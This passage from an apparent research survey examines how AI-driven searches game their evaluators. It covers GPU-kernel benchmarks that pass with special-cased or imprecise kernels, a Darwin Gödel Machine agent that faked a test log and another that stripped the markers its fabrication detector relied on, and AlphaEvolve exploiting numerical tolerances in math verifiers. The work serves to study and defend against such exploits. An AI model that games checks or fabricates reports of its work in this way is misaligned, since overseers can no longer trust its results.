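The Stanford lab also proposed a check that needs no test inputs. A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so much data per second, so every calculation has a minimum time. The lab's example is multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100, with each number stored in two bytes.

The first limit is how fast the GPU can do the arithmetic. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or roughly 137 billion, operations. The H100's stated peak for this kind of number is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

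Memory bandwidth sets the other lower limit on the run time. The kernel has to read two matrices and write one, which comes to 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum run time is the longer of the two limits, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish faster than that, something is wrong.

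The check is easy to apply and would expose many absurd speedups, but it can also pass invalid kernels and reject correct ones. A kernel that skips its work passes if its reported time is 0.2 milliseconds. Correct kernels can be rejected because the limit depends on the method of calculation as well as the task. The diagonal-matrix task can be done by scaling the rows of a matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of four-byte numbers, that means moving about 134 megabytes, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds. Applying the 0.138-millisecond limit to this task would reject a correct kernel as physically impossible. The limit has to be based on the fastest correct method, which the reference code does not always use.

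NVIDIA built a whole benchmark around such limits. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models, most of them with many different input sizes, and calculated a minimum time for each. If b is the baseline's time, s the minimum and t the kernel's time, the score is

(b − s) / ((t − s) + (b − s)).

With b = 1 millisecond and s = 0.2, a kernel that takes 1 millisecond scores 0.5, one that takes 0.4 scores 0.8, and one that reaches the minimum of 0.2 scores 1. The public leaderboard appears to cap the score at 1, so an impossibly fast kernel can earn at most twice the baseline's score. The cap limits how much a false score can distort an average, but a search that ranks its candidates will still put a false score of 1 first.

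Before releasing the benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser against every candidate problem and dropped those that it could game. Their evaluator also holds the GPU's clock speed constant, clears one of its caches, runs the candidate in a separate process and scans the code for known tricks. They still had to reject 14.5% of their own optimiser's submissions (589) as reward hacks, not including any hacks they failed to detect.

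### How much the repairs catch

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an exploit that several of the earlier repairs would have missed. The standard tests drew their inputs from numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the size used in the test, and otherwise ran correct code. The kernel scored a 374x speedup. Testing more input sizes would not expose it, because it computes ReLU correctly at every other size.

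The repaired tests keep the size of the inputs and change their values. Hidden tests multiply the usual inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel has to pass all four. Multiplying by −1 exposed most of the failures. The repair also cut the tolerance to 0.001 and made the comparison with PyTorch fairer by switching on TF32, a mode that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs with a small loss of precision. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. In Level 2 nearly all of the fall came from the faster baseline, while in Level 1 the hidden tests alone reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17. These kernels came from single prompts, with no evolutionary search to look for weaknesses in the tests.

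After these changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review them all, and both flagged the same six. A manual review cleared two and confirmed that the other four were hacks that had passed every hidden test.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the correct kernels on KernelBenchX, a 2026 benchmark with 176 tasks, were slower than PyTorch. Repeated revision made more kernels compile but lowered their average speedup, so an increase in the number of correct kernels is weak evidence of progress in speed.

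Most of these repairs were presented with a few examples of what they had caught, which don't show how much they miss. Du and colleagues tried to measure this by planting bugs in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They used fixed rules to make small changes, such as turning a plus into a minus or removing an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other. This produced 10,303 faulty versions, but they counted only the 7,384 for which they had found a fair input that exposed the fault.

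KernelBench's official check missed 16.9% of these. The rate depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Missed by the official check |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a wrong sign | 8.7% |
| Reading or writing the wrong position | 14.4% |
| Edges of the data | 22.9% |
| Threads that fail to wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Too little numerical precision | 78.6% |

Adding more random inputs of the same kind would hardly help. If all the inputs are positive, a kernel that leaves out ReLU gives the right answer however often the test runs.

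KernelBench-Verified's changes raised the detection rate by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 from the hidden inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. Because the input sizes stay the same, rescaling the input values cannot expose faults at the edges of the data. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because they consider writing a kernel for one size legitimate optimisation. That is reasonable for a kernel that will only ever be used at one size, but passing the tests does not show that a kernel works at other sizes.

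Harsher tests can also reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels can give slightly different answers because they add numbers in a different order and so round differently, and extreme inputs enlarge the difference. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that tests kernels on random inputs of widely varying size, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Carefully selecting two inputs per problem worked better, catching 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the official five inputs. The selected inputs also caught 94.8% of faults that had not been used to select them.

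Planted bugs only roughly approximate exploits. A rule determines where the bugs are placed, while a search keeps whatever scores well and so tends to collect the cases that a check misses. A miss rate of 16.9% for planted bugs therefore probably understates the risk when a search selects the top scorer from thousands of candidates.

### Checks around a large search in 2026

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon guarded a program-evolution system that ran more than a thousand agents at once. On 11 November 2026, the system's kernels ranked first on the three SOL-ExecBench leaderboards the team entered. They were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. The median kernel has about 7,000 lines, so people could not read the code as fast as the agents wrote it.

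The team kept its checks outside the language model and made them stricter for kernels that mattered more. Every candidate kernel must pass the benchmark's own test on every input size before it enters the archive. A candidate that becomes the new best must then pass a robustness check, which uses extreme input values and sizes that the benchmark never uses. If it fails, it loses its place as the best, and the system reports the failure to the language model that directs the search.

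Kernels that the team submits to the public leaderboard go through twelve checks. Some repeat the correctness test and run the robustness check with 16 random seeds on the exact code to be submitted. Others look for memory errors, unauthorised use of lower precision, known reward hacks and outputs that are not recomputed on each call. The kernel must also build within the site's time limit and pass a trial run of the official evaluation and a code review. A submission tool blocks any kernel without a clean record, and a daily audit reviews the commands the agents have run. The site's own evaluation is the twelfth check.

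The robustness check covered 94.9% of new bests but only 2.6% of all candidates. An earlier version had let the agents run the check themselves, which took up an estimated quarter of their reserved GPU time. Of the new bests that the team checked, 95.9% were robust and 1.8% were not. The remaining 2.3% presumably had no clear result, for instance because the check ran out of time.

Even a rate of 1.8% matters, because all of these kernels had passed the official test on every input size. At that rate, a search with a hundred new bests would put about two faulty kernels at the top of its archive. One faulty kernel computed part of a vision model at lower precision and ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It failed on some of the extra sizes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums. Two rounds of repair reduced the speedup to 4.17, but the search then built on the repaired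 version and reached 15.20. On another problem, the team accepted a drop in speedup from 1.62 to 0.48 to get a sound kernel.

Qu and colleagues also banned kernels from timing several versions of the same code on first use and keeping the fastest, as kernels had done on one problem. The team treated this as a reward hack, although ordinary software often tunes itself in the same way. Removing it cut the speedup from 25.36 to 23.88, but the search soon recovered to 25.42. Nearly all of the speed had therefore come from the kernel's design.

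The team also found a fault in its own scorer, which for a while had accepted evaluations as correct when they had run on too few input sizes. The system's reward is the geometric mean of the speedups over all the sizes, so leaving one out can raise it. For example, a kernel with speedups of 4, 4 and 1 on three sizes has a geometric mean of about 2.5, but the result is 4 if the scorer leaves out the third size. The team demoted the affected kernels, which lowered the best results on some problems.

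## How did a self-modifying coding agent defeat the check on its own behaviour?

In May 2025, Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Each new agent is produced by an earlier one editing its own code. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on to catch false claims.

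### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the newer system uses scores on coding tasks instead. Its ability to recognise improvements is therefore limited by how accurately its evaluator measures them.

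The search starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views files and overwrites them. The underlying language model stays frozen, so an agent can change its prompts, its tools and the order in which it works, but not the model. Each round has five steps:

1. The controlling software picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
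3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The evaluator runs the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The agents cannot edit the software that manages the archive and picks the parents. That software gives each agent a weight

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))).

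Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be the parent. Once the better agent has ten children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.045 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Agents with a perfect score are excluded from selection because they have nothing left to improve.

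Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes to the project's code pass tests it never sees. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

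Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. One agent gained a tool that replaces a single passage in a file, whereas the original could only overwrite the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one. The archive mattered too. A search that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%.

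### The test run that never happened

A language model cannot run a command itself. It writes a request in a set format, and the agent's code runs the command and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind their SWE-bench agents, sometimes wrote both the request and the output as ordinary text when its input had grown very long, and no command ran.

In the paper's example, the model was working on a database feature of Django, a Python web framework. It wrote a log showing six tests passing in 0.001 seconds, although none of them had run. It then described what each test had supposedly verified and said the short time was expected because the tests only imitated the database program.

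The false log then became part of the model's input, so in later steps the model treated its code changes as tested, according to Sakana AI's announcement of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The fake log isn't an evaluation exploit under the definition used here, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. A made-up test run doesn't raise the score, and probably lowers it by hiding errors that the agent could still have fixed. Sakana AI presents the log as a case of the system hacking its reward function, which seems to be the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination. They use "objective hacking" to mean scoring well on a set objective without solving the problem behind it, and apply the term to what happened when they tried to get rid of the hallucination.

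### An experiment to stop the fabrication

For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the search the same but changed the goal, scoring each agent on how well it avoided made-up tool use. They ran the search for 150 rounds and tested every agent on only three SWE-bench tasks. They reasoned that three would be enough because a model that fabricates tool use on one task is likely to do so on others.

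An agent could earn up to two points per task:

- It earned the first point if the detector found no made-up tool use in the log.
- It could earn the second only if it had the first, and only if the model had used a tool every time the agent called it.

The final score was the average over the three tasks. The second point presumably guards against an agent that avoids fabrication by hardly using tools. Neither point depends on whether the agent solves the task.

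When the agent really used a tool, its code labelled the tool's name, input and result in the log with special markers. The detector searched for these markers in the text that the model itself had written. If it found any, the model had imitated the record of a tool call.

The detector catches a fabricated record only if the record copies the markers. The model seems to have imitated the agent's format closely, since the fake Django log contains labels for a tool's result and for the model's response to it. A test run made up in plain prose, such as "all six tests passed", would have escaped the detector from the start.

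The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers. The researchers report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no figures.

Node 96, an agent numbered by its place in the search, had the second-highest score, 1.67. If each point was all or nothing, it got full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to make fabrication easier to spot. The search then tried several remedies, including deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text if the agent's code had no record of running it.

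Zhang and colleagues write that node 96 reduced the problem to some extent without objective hacking. The deletion remedy is close to objective hacking, because it also removes the evidence that the detector looks for. But it still helps, because the model continues to fabricate results but can't build on them once they are kept out of its later input.

Three tasks are also too few to show how much node 96 had improved. An agent with a 30% chance of fabricating, independently on each task, would still have a clean record on all three about a third of the time. The researchers expected fabrication to cluster within agents, which makes a clean record more informative, but they don't report testing node 96 on more tasks.

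Node 114, only two modifications away from the starting agent, scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem.

### What the code change did

The second modification rewrote the agent's code for recording tool calls. The old code added separate log entries for the tool's name, input and result, each labelled with one of the special markers. The new code put all three in a single entry under ordinary field names. It recorded the model's response to the tool similarly.

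The log kept all the information about real tool calls but no longer contained the markers. The model had probably been copying them from earlier entries in its input, and it now had none to copy. The table shows what the detector would find in each case. The bottom row depends on this explanation, which fits the code and Sakana AI's account of how logs re-enter the input, although Zhang and colleagues do not state it.

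| What happens | With the original log format | After node 114's change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really runs the tests | The model's own text has no markers, so the detector finds nothing | The model's own text has no markers, so the detector finds nothing |
| The model makes up a test run | The model's text copies the markers, and the detector reports a fabrication | The model's text has no markers to copy, so the detector finds nothing |

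The detector treated the absence of markers as good behaviour, but it could not distinguish an agent that had stopped fabricating from one whose fabrications no longer carried markers. The second point required real tool use, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how that check recognised a tool call once the markers were gone.

Node 114 removed something the evaluator needed and left the evaluator's code unchanged, as did the GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers. Hiding the checking functions could not prevent this, because the agent's own code wrote the markers and the agent could edit that code.

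The search's rules may have limited the exploit's spread. If the researchers treated 2.0 as a perfect score when they reused the parent-selection rule, node 114 could not become a parent, and no later agent could inherit its change. That protection would be accidental, and an exploit that scored 1.67 would have stayed eligible, with one of the highest weights in the archive.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive's record of every code change, which let people trace what each agent had altered. Its announcement describes markers being removed "in some cases", but the paper documents only node 114.

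### Was it deliberate?

Sakana AI describes the change as "sabotaging" the detection function and calls for work to stop the model from "attempting to cheat". Some of the evidence supports this reading. The agent was explicitly instructed to leave the markers alone. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", so the model did not delete them by accident while working on something else. The agent could not see the functions that used the markers, but the instruction indicated that they mattered.

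But the edit also looks like routine tidying. Programmers often replace loose text labels with one structured record because other software can read it more easily. A reviewer who didn't know about the detector would probably approve the change. The printed code doesn't mention detection or the score, and language models sometimes fail to follow instructions for reasons other than gaming a score.

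Agents hacked more often when they could see the checking functions, which is better evidence that models can target a check. If they hacked only by accident while tidying code, being able to read the detector's code should have made little difference. But this result describes the experiments in general, and node 114 came from a run in which the functions were hidden. The size of the difference is also hard to judge without the number of runs and hacks in each condition.

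The printed code alone doesn't settle whether the modification was meant to defeat the check. The most useful evidence would be o1's proposal for the modification and the text the agent wrote while carrying it out. If either discussed how to avoid detection, the case for intent would be much stronger. The project's code repository, also titled *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the language models' output logs from the paper's experiments, so outsiders may be able to look for this evidence.

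Whatever the agent's motive, an innocent edit with the same effect would have ranked just as high. This is a reason not to rely on human or language-model reviewers to look for signs of bad intent. Reviewers need to know what the evaluator reads and whether the candidate can change it.

### Could the main results be exploits too?

The same worry applies to the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, because o1's prompt for proposing an improvement included the private tests for the failed task and their results. The model could have passed on the answer, and the agent could have stored it in its own code.

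Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility. Their prompt told o1 to propose general improvements rather than fixes for a particular problem or project. They also inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers or code fitted to specific private tests.

The main score was harder to fake than the fabrication score. It depended on whether the finished code passed SWE-bench's tests, so an agent could not raise it by changing how it logged its actions.

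Zhang and colleagues also point to tests in which the evolved agents kept their advantage under new conditions. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Test of the evolved agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
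| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot agent, run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The results with other models on SWE-bench are weak evidence about stored answers, because an agent with the solutions written into its code would do just as well with a different model on the same tasks. The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot is a better test, because answers to SWE-bench tasks are useless there. It solved 28.9% of the exercises, nearly as many as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. In a further test, an agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

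The evidence for Polyglot is weaker. With either Claude model, the evolved agent solved only about three more of the 225 exercises than the starting agent, so most of its advantage seems to depend on o3-mini, the model used during the search. This looks like overfitting to that model rather than an exploit. The evolved agent's gain on SWE-bench is small enough to be chance.

Some of the Polyglot gain also came from selection. The score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 exercises that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues rightly give the lower figure in their summary. They report no comparable score on fresh SWE-bench tasks.

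Another group, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), reran the Darwin Gödel Machine for *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using newer language models and a smaller budget. The method raised the share of tasks solved from 40.0% to 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and from 20.3% to 27.1% on Polyglot. These gains are smaller than in the original paper, but the starting agents were better and the conditions differed. Together with the transfer to Polyglot, the rerun makes it unlikely that the original SWE-bench gain was mainly an exploit, although the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

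### What the successors changed

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* places the Darwin Gödel Machine in a growing group of agents that rewrite themselves. Two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine show how researchers have dealt with the risk that such agents game their evaluations.

In the original system, a fixed procedure proposed new features. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. The agent still cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also cannot change how parents are chosen. They say these limits are partly meant to prevent "evaluation gaming".

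The boundary would stop an agent from rewriting the evaluator, but node 114 didn't do that. A hyperagent may still edit its own logging, so a detector that depended on the agent's log would have the same weakness. The main experiments avoid this weakness by scoring results, such as whether code passes its tests or how well a simulated robot moves.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also keep a set of test tasks that neither the agent nor the search can use. They say this prevents test answers from leaking but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", meaning the score that guides the search. An agent that gamed this score might well do badly on the held-out tasks, but this would expose the gaming only after the search had used its rounds to build on that agent. In their safety discussion, they treat gaming as a risk and describe no case from their own runs.

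On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score across five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original system's gain. Another headline gain could mislead even though it involved no exploit. Accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, but the researchers point out that the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. One intermediate version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, about what a coin toss would score. It is more informative to compare the 71% with the 63% scored by an existing AI reviewer.

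In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was otherwise off limits. The new rules seemed to do better than random choice but worse than the hand-written rule, although neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest letting agents modify the evaluation process too in future work. That would remove the main current protection against gaming, so the system would need another check that agents could not edit.

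The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the original system's code but chooses parents differently. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform. Their system therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, and favours agents with a high combined success rate.

Pooling makes the estimate less sensitive to luck, but it could also let a child's false score raise its parent's weight. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks without an exploit and its only child passes 20 of 20 with one. The family's success rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, so the search becomes more likely to return to the parent as well as to the child. In the original system, a child's score had no effect on its parent's weight.

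In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a self-modifying agent may change in unexpected ways. Their stated precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code from affecting other systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran in a sandbox, which protects the computer from the agent but does not protect the score, so node 114 could defeat the check without leaving it.

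They took more care to check for overfitting. Their best agent raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4% on the 500 SWE-bench tasks used in the search. They then removed those tasks from a related benchmark and tested the agent on the remaining 207, where the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The gain on unseen tasks was smaller (5.3 points against 8.2), but it suggests much of the improvement did not come from overfitting.

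## How did AlphaEvolve exploit mathematical verifiers?

AlphaEvolve found mathematical constructions that passed the verifier's check without meeting the intended condition, because code usually checks such conditions only approximately. In the study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues, it also manipulated language models that formed part of the evaluator. Mathematical constructions should still be easier to score than GPU kernels, because there is no timing noise and a set of points either meets a condition or doesn't.

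According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the study's four authors, wrote in a blog post also titled *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code, and that designing a verifier without them took considerable human effort.

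Most of the experiments used what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Each candidate is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a better construction than the best one so far. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of constructions, any of which the verifier might wrongly accept. Search mode also adds a new way for a false construction to spread, because later programs start from the best construction as well as the best code.

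### Points placed almost on top of each other

Tao's main example comes from Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in virtually the same place, so their distances passed as equal.

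Twelve vertices are enough to show how this works. Put four of them near each corner of a triangle with sides of length 1, in a short row at right angles to the line from the previous corner. Neighbours in a row are 0.00001 apart. Seen from the previous corner, a point that lies s to one side is √(1 + s²) away, or about 1 + s²/2. The two inner points in the row are 0.000005 to the side and the two outer ones 0.000015, so their distances are:

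- 1.0000000000125 for the inner points
- 1.0000000001125 for the outer points

These four values differ by one part in ten billion. A verifier that ignores differences below one part in a billion would treat them as equal. The same happens at every other vertex, so the polygon would pass as a counterexample to a problem that has been open for decades.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by fixing the polygon's overall size and dividing each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. They probably squared it because dividing by the side length alone would still have rewarded moving the points together. In the example, halving the spacing makes both the differences in distance and the squared side length four times smaller, so the score does not improve. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians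 already knew to exist, but it found none in which every vertex has four.

Other verifiers in the study had similar guards. One problem was to find sets of points that contain no convex polygon with a given number of corners. Its verifier gave a score of minus infinity if two points were very close or three were nearly in a line. Another was to determine whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. AlphaEvolve could have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors, so the verifier required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve still found seven cylinders whose total error was about 10⁻²³, small enough that mathematicians could try to turn the result into a proof. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

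### Conditions checked only at sample points

Many problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can evaluate it at only finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues list this limitation among those that AlphaEvolve exploited.

Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other nine points, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.35. With a grid ten times as fine, the verifier would reject this function but accept (x − 0.30)(x − 0.31), which is negative between 0.30 and 0.31. Smaller violations can still pass on a finer grid, and a search that gains from them will tend to find them.

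Interval arithmetic closes the gap by calculating with ranges in place of single numbers. Here is the same function on the whole range from 0.3 to 0.4:

If x is in [0.3, 0.4], then x − 0.3 is in [0, 0.1] and x − 0.4 is in [−0.1, 0]. The product is therefore in [−0.01, 0].

The verifier cannot confirm that the function is non-negative on this range, so it rejects it. On the range from 0.5 to 0.6, the two factors are in [0.2, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.2], so the product is in [0.02, 0.06]. This one calculation proves that the function is positive at every point in that range. A computer also rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so rounding errors cannot make the answer wrong.

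However, the calculated ranges can be too wide. The function's true lowest value is −0.0025, but the calculation allows values as low as −0.01. A verifier may therefore reject a good function unless it splits the input range into smaller pieces, which takes more time.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether it equals 0.3 fails. With fractions, 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10, and the verifier needs no tolerance. But not every number can be written as a fraction. In a problem about how many points can lie on how many lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact but excluded some arrangements that need other coordinates.

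Tao recommends both methods, along with scores that assume the worst about any remaining uncertainty. Such a score can even let candidates choose how finely to divide a function for the calculation, because it subtracts the largest error that the division could cause. Without this subtraction, the score would reward whichever division hid the most error.

### The moving sofa

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. In Georgiev and colleagues' version, a candidate specifies a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator starts with a shape that fills the corridor and removes every part that would leave the corridor along the path. The score is the area that remains.

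A verifier that checked only the listed positions would be easy to exploit. A path could list one position before the corner and one after it. A rectangle 1 unit wide and 100 units long fits in both arms of the corridor, so it would score 100 even though it could never make the turn. Tao calls such effects "clipping", the video-game term for an object passing through a wall.

The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed in the corridor at all times, including between the listed positions. With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the largest possible area, which is about 2.2195. For a sofa that has to turn both left and right, it came within 1.5% of the best known shape.

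AlphaEvolve did better on a less studied, three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the corridor turns once sideways and once upwards. Georgiev and colleagues report a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, which they call a rigorous lower bound, and estimate its true volume at 1.84. They estimate the better of two earlier designs at 1.77.

### Re-checking the three-dimensional record

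*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) reran the published evaluator on AlphaEvolve's path and then on several new ones. The result depends on the evaluator's grid spacing, which sets how finely it divides the sofa into cubes, and its motion tolerance, which limits how far the sofa moves in each step.

| Path | Grid spacing | Motion tolerance | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
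| AlphaEvolve's | 0.002 | Loose | 1.7701 |
| AlphaEvolve's | 0.005 | Tight | 1.7595 |
| AlphaEvolve's | 0.002 | Tight | 1.8179 |
| Tang's best | 0.002 | Tight | 1.8355 |
| Tang's best | 0.001 | Tight | 1.8558 |

The published figure of 1.81 holds only with the right settings. Changing them moves AlphaEvolve's result by more than 0.05, while Tang's path improves on it by 0.018 with the same settings. The rest of the increase to 1.8558 comes from the finer grid, so comparing 1.8558 with 1.81 would exaggerate how much better Tang's path is. Using a finer grid is still appropriate for proving that a large sofa exists, because it can establish a larger one.

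Tang also examined whether the evaluator proves what Georgiev and colleagues say it does. The evaluator splits each step into slides along the three axes and a rotation. During a rotation, each grid point moves along an arc, and the evaluator draws a box around the arc and tests whether its eight corners are inside the corridor. Tang proved that if all the corners of a box are inside this corridor, the whole box is, so no grid point can pass through a wall undetected.

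In the next stage, the evaluator counts a cube if 64 grid points in and around it all stay inside the corridor, but nobody has proved that the whole cube then stays inside. Near the corridor's inner edges, part of a rotating cube could cross the wall between two grid points. The evaluator also doesn't check that the sofa is in one piece. Tang checked every path on coarser grids and found a single piece each time, which makes a disconnected sofa unlikely. There is no sign that any path benefited from either gap, but "rigorous" was too strong a word for the 1.81, and Tang's own record depends on the same unproved step from grid points to whole cubes.

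Tang's searches did exploit the simpler score that guided them, although they used conventional optimisers with no language model. In one run the score climbed to 1.890, but recalculating it from the final path gave 1.841. The optimiser had spread out the positions on the path, and the score was calculated from too few positions between them. In another run, a gain of 0.0040 fell to 0.0005 when measured on a grid twice as fine. To correct this, Tang recalculated the intermediate positions at regular intervals and confirmed each gain on a finer grid.

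### Circle packing and the sixth decimal place

A tolerance can also decide a ranking when the leading results are very close. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, some evaluators accept small overlaps because rounding can make touching circles appear to overlap. With a tolerance of 0.000001, two circles whose centres are 0.5 apart can each have a radius of 0.2500005, when the correct limit is 0.25.

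A program can enlarge all 26 circles in this way by adding half the tolerance to every radius. Touching circles then overlap by exactly the tolerance, and circles at the edge extend outside the square by half of it. The evaluator accepts both. The sum of the radii rises by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013. Moving the centres slightly apart as well would add about 0.0000026 more. The 0.000013 increase is about twice the gap between two values reported for the problem, 2.635977 and 2.635983. The lower value appears in *EvoDuet* (2026), which describes a system that searches the web while it evolves programs.

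*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the tolerances of several systems. The paper's own system, which has the same name, builds on OpenEvolve and can also train the language model during the search. The last column of the table gives the sum of the radii after subtracting the full tolerance from each one. The OpenEvolve row gives only the tolerance and the resulting gain.

| System | Tolerance | Gain from enlarging every circle | Reported sum | Sum after shrinking |
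|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 0 | 2.6358628 | 2.6358628 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.000001 | 0.000013 | – | – |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.0000001 | 0.0000013 | 2.6359833 | 2.6359807 |
| ThetaEvolve | 0.000001 | 0.000013 | 2.6359857 | 2.6359597 |

Reducing every radius by the tolerance t guarantees a packing that meets the strict conditions. Two circles that overlap by at most t no longer overlap, because the sum of their radii falls by 2t. A circle that sticks out of the square by at most t now fits inside. The reduction lowers the total of the 26 radii by 26t, or 0.000026 for ThetaEvolve.

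ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve still beat AlphaEvolve by about 0.0001 after shrinking, so the tolerance does not explain their lead. But ThetaEvolve, which was ahead of ShinkaEvolve before shrinking, is behind it afterward. Neither ranking of these two means much, because shrinking by the full tolerance usually removes more than necessary. Wang and colleagues report a strict result of 2.63598308 after a smaller reduction.

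Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, checked a packing with no tolerance at all. The packing lists each centre and radius to 50 decimal places, and the checking program treats them as exact fractions. For each pair of circles, it tests whether

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

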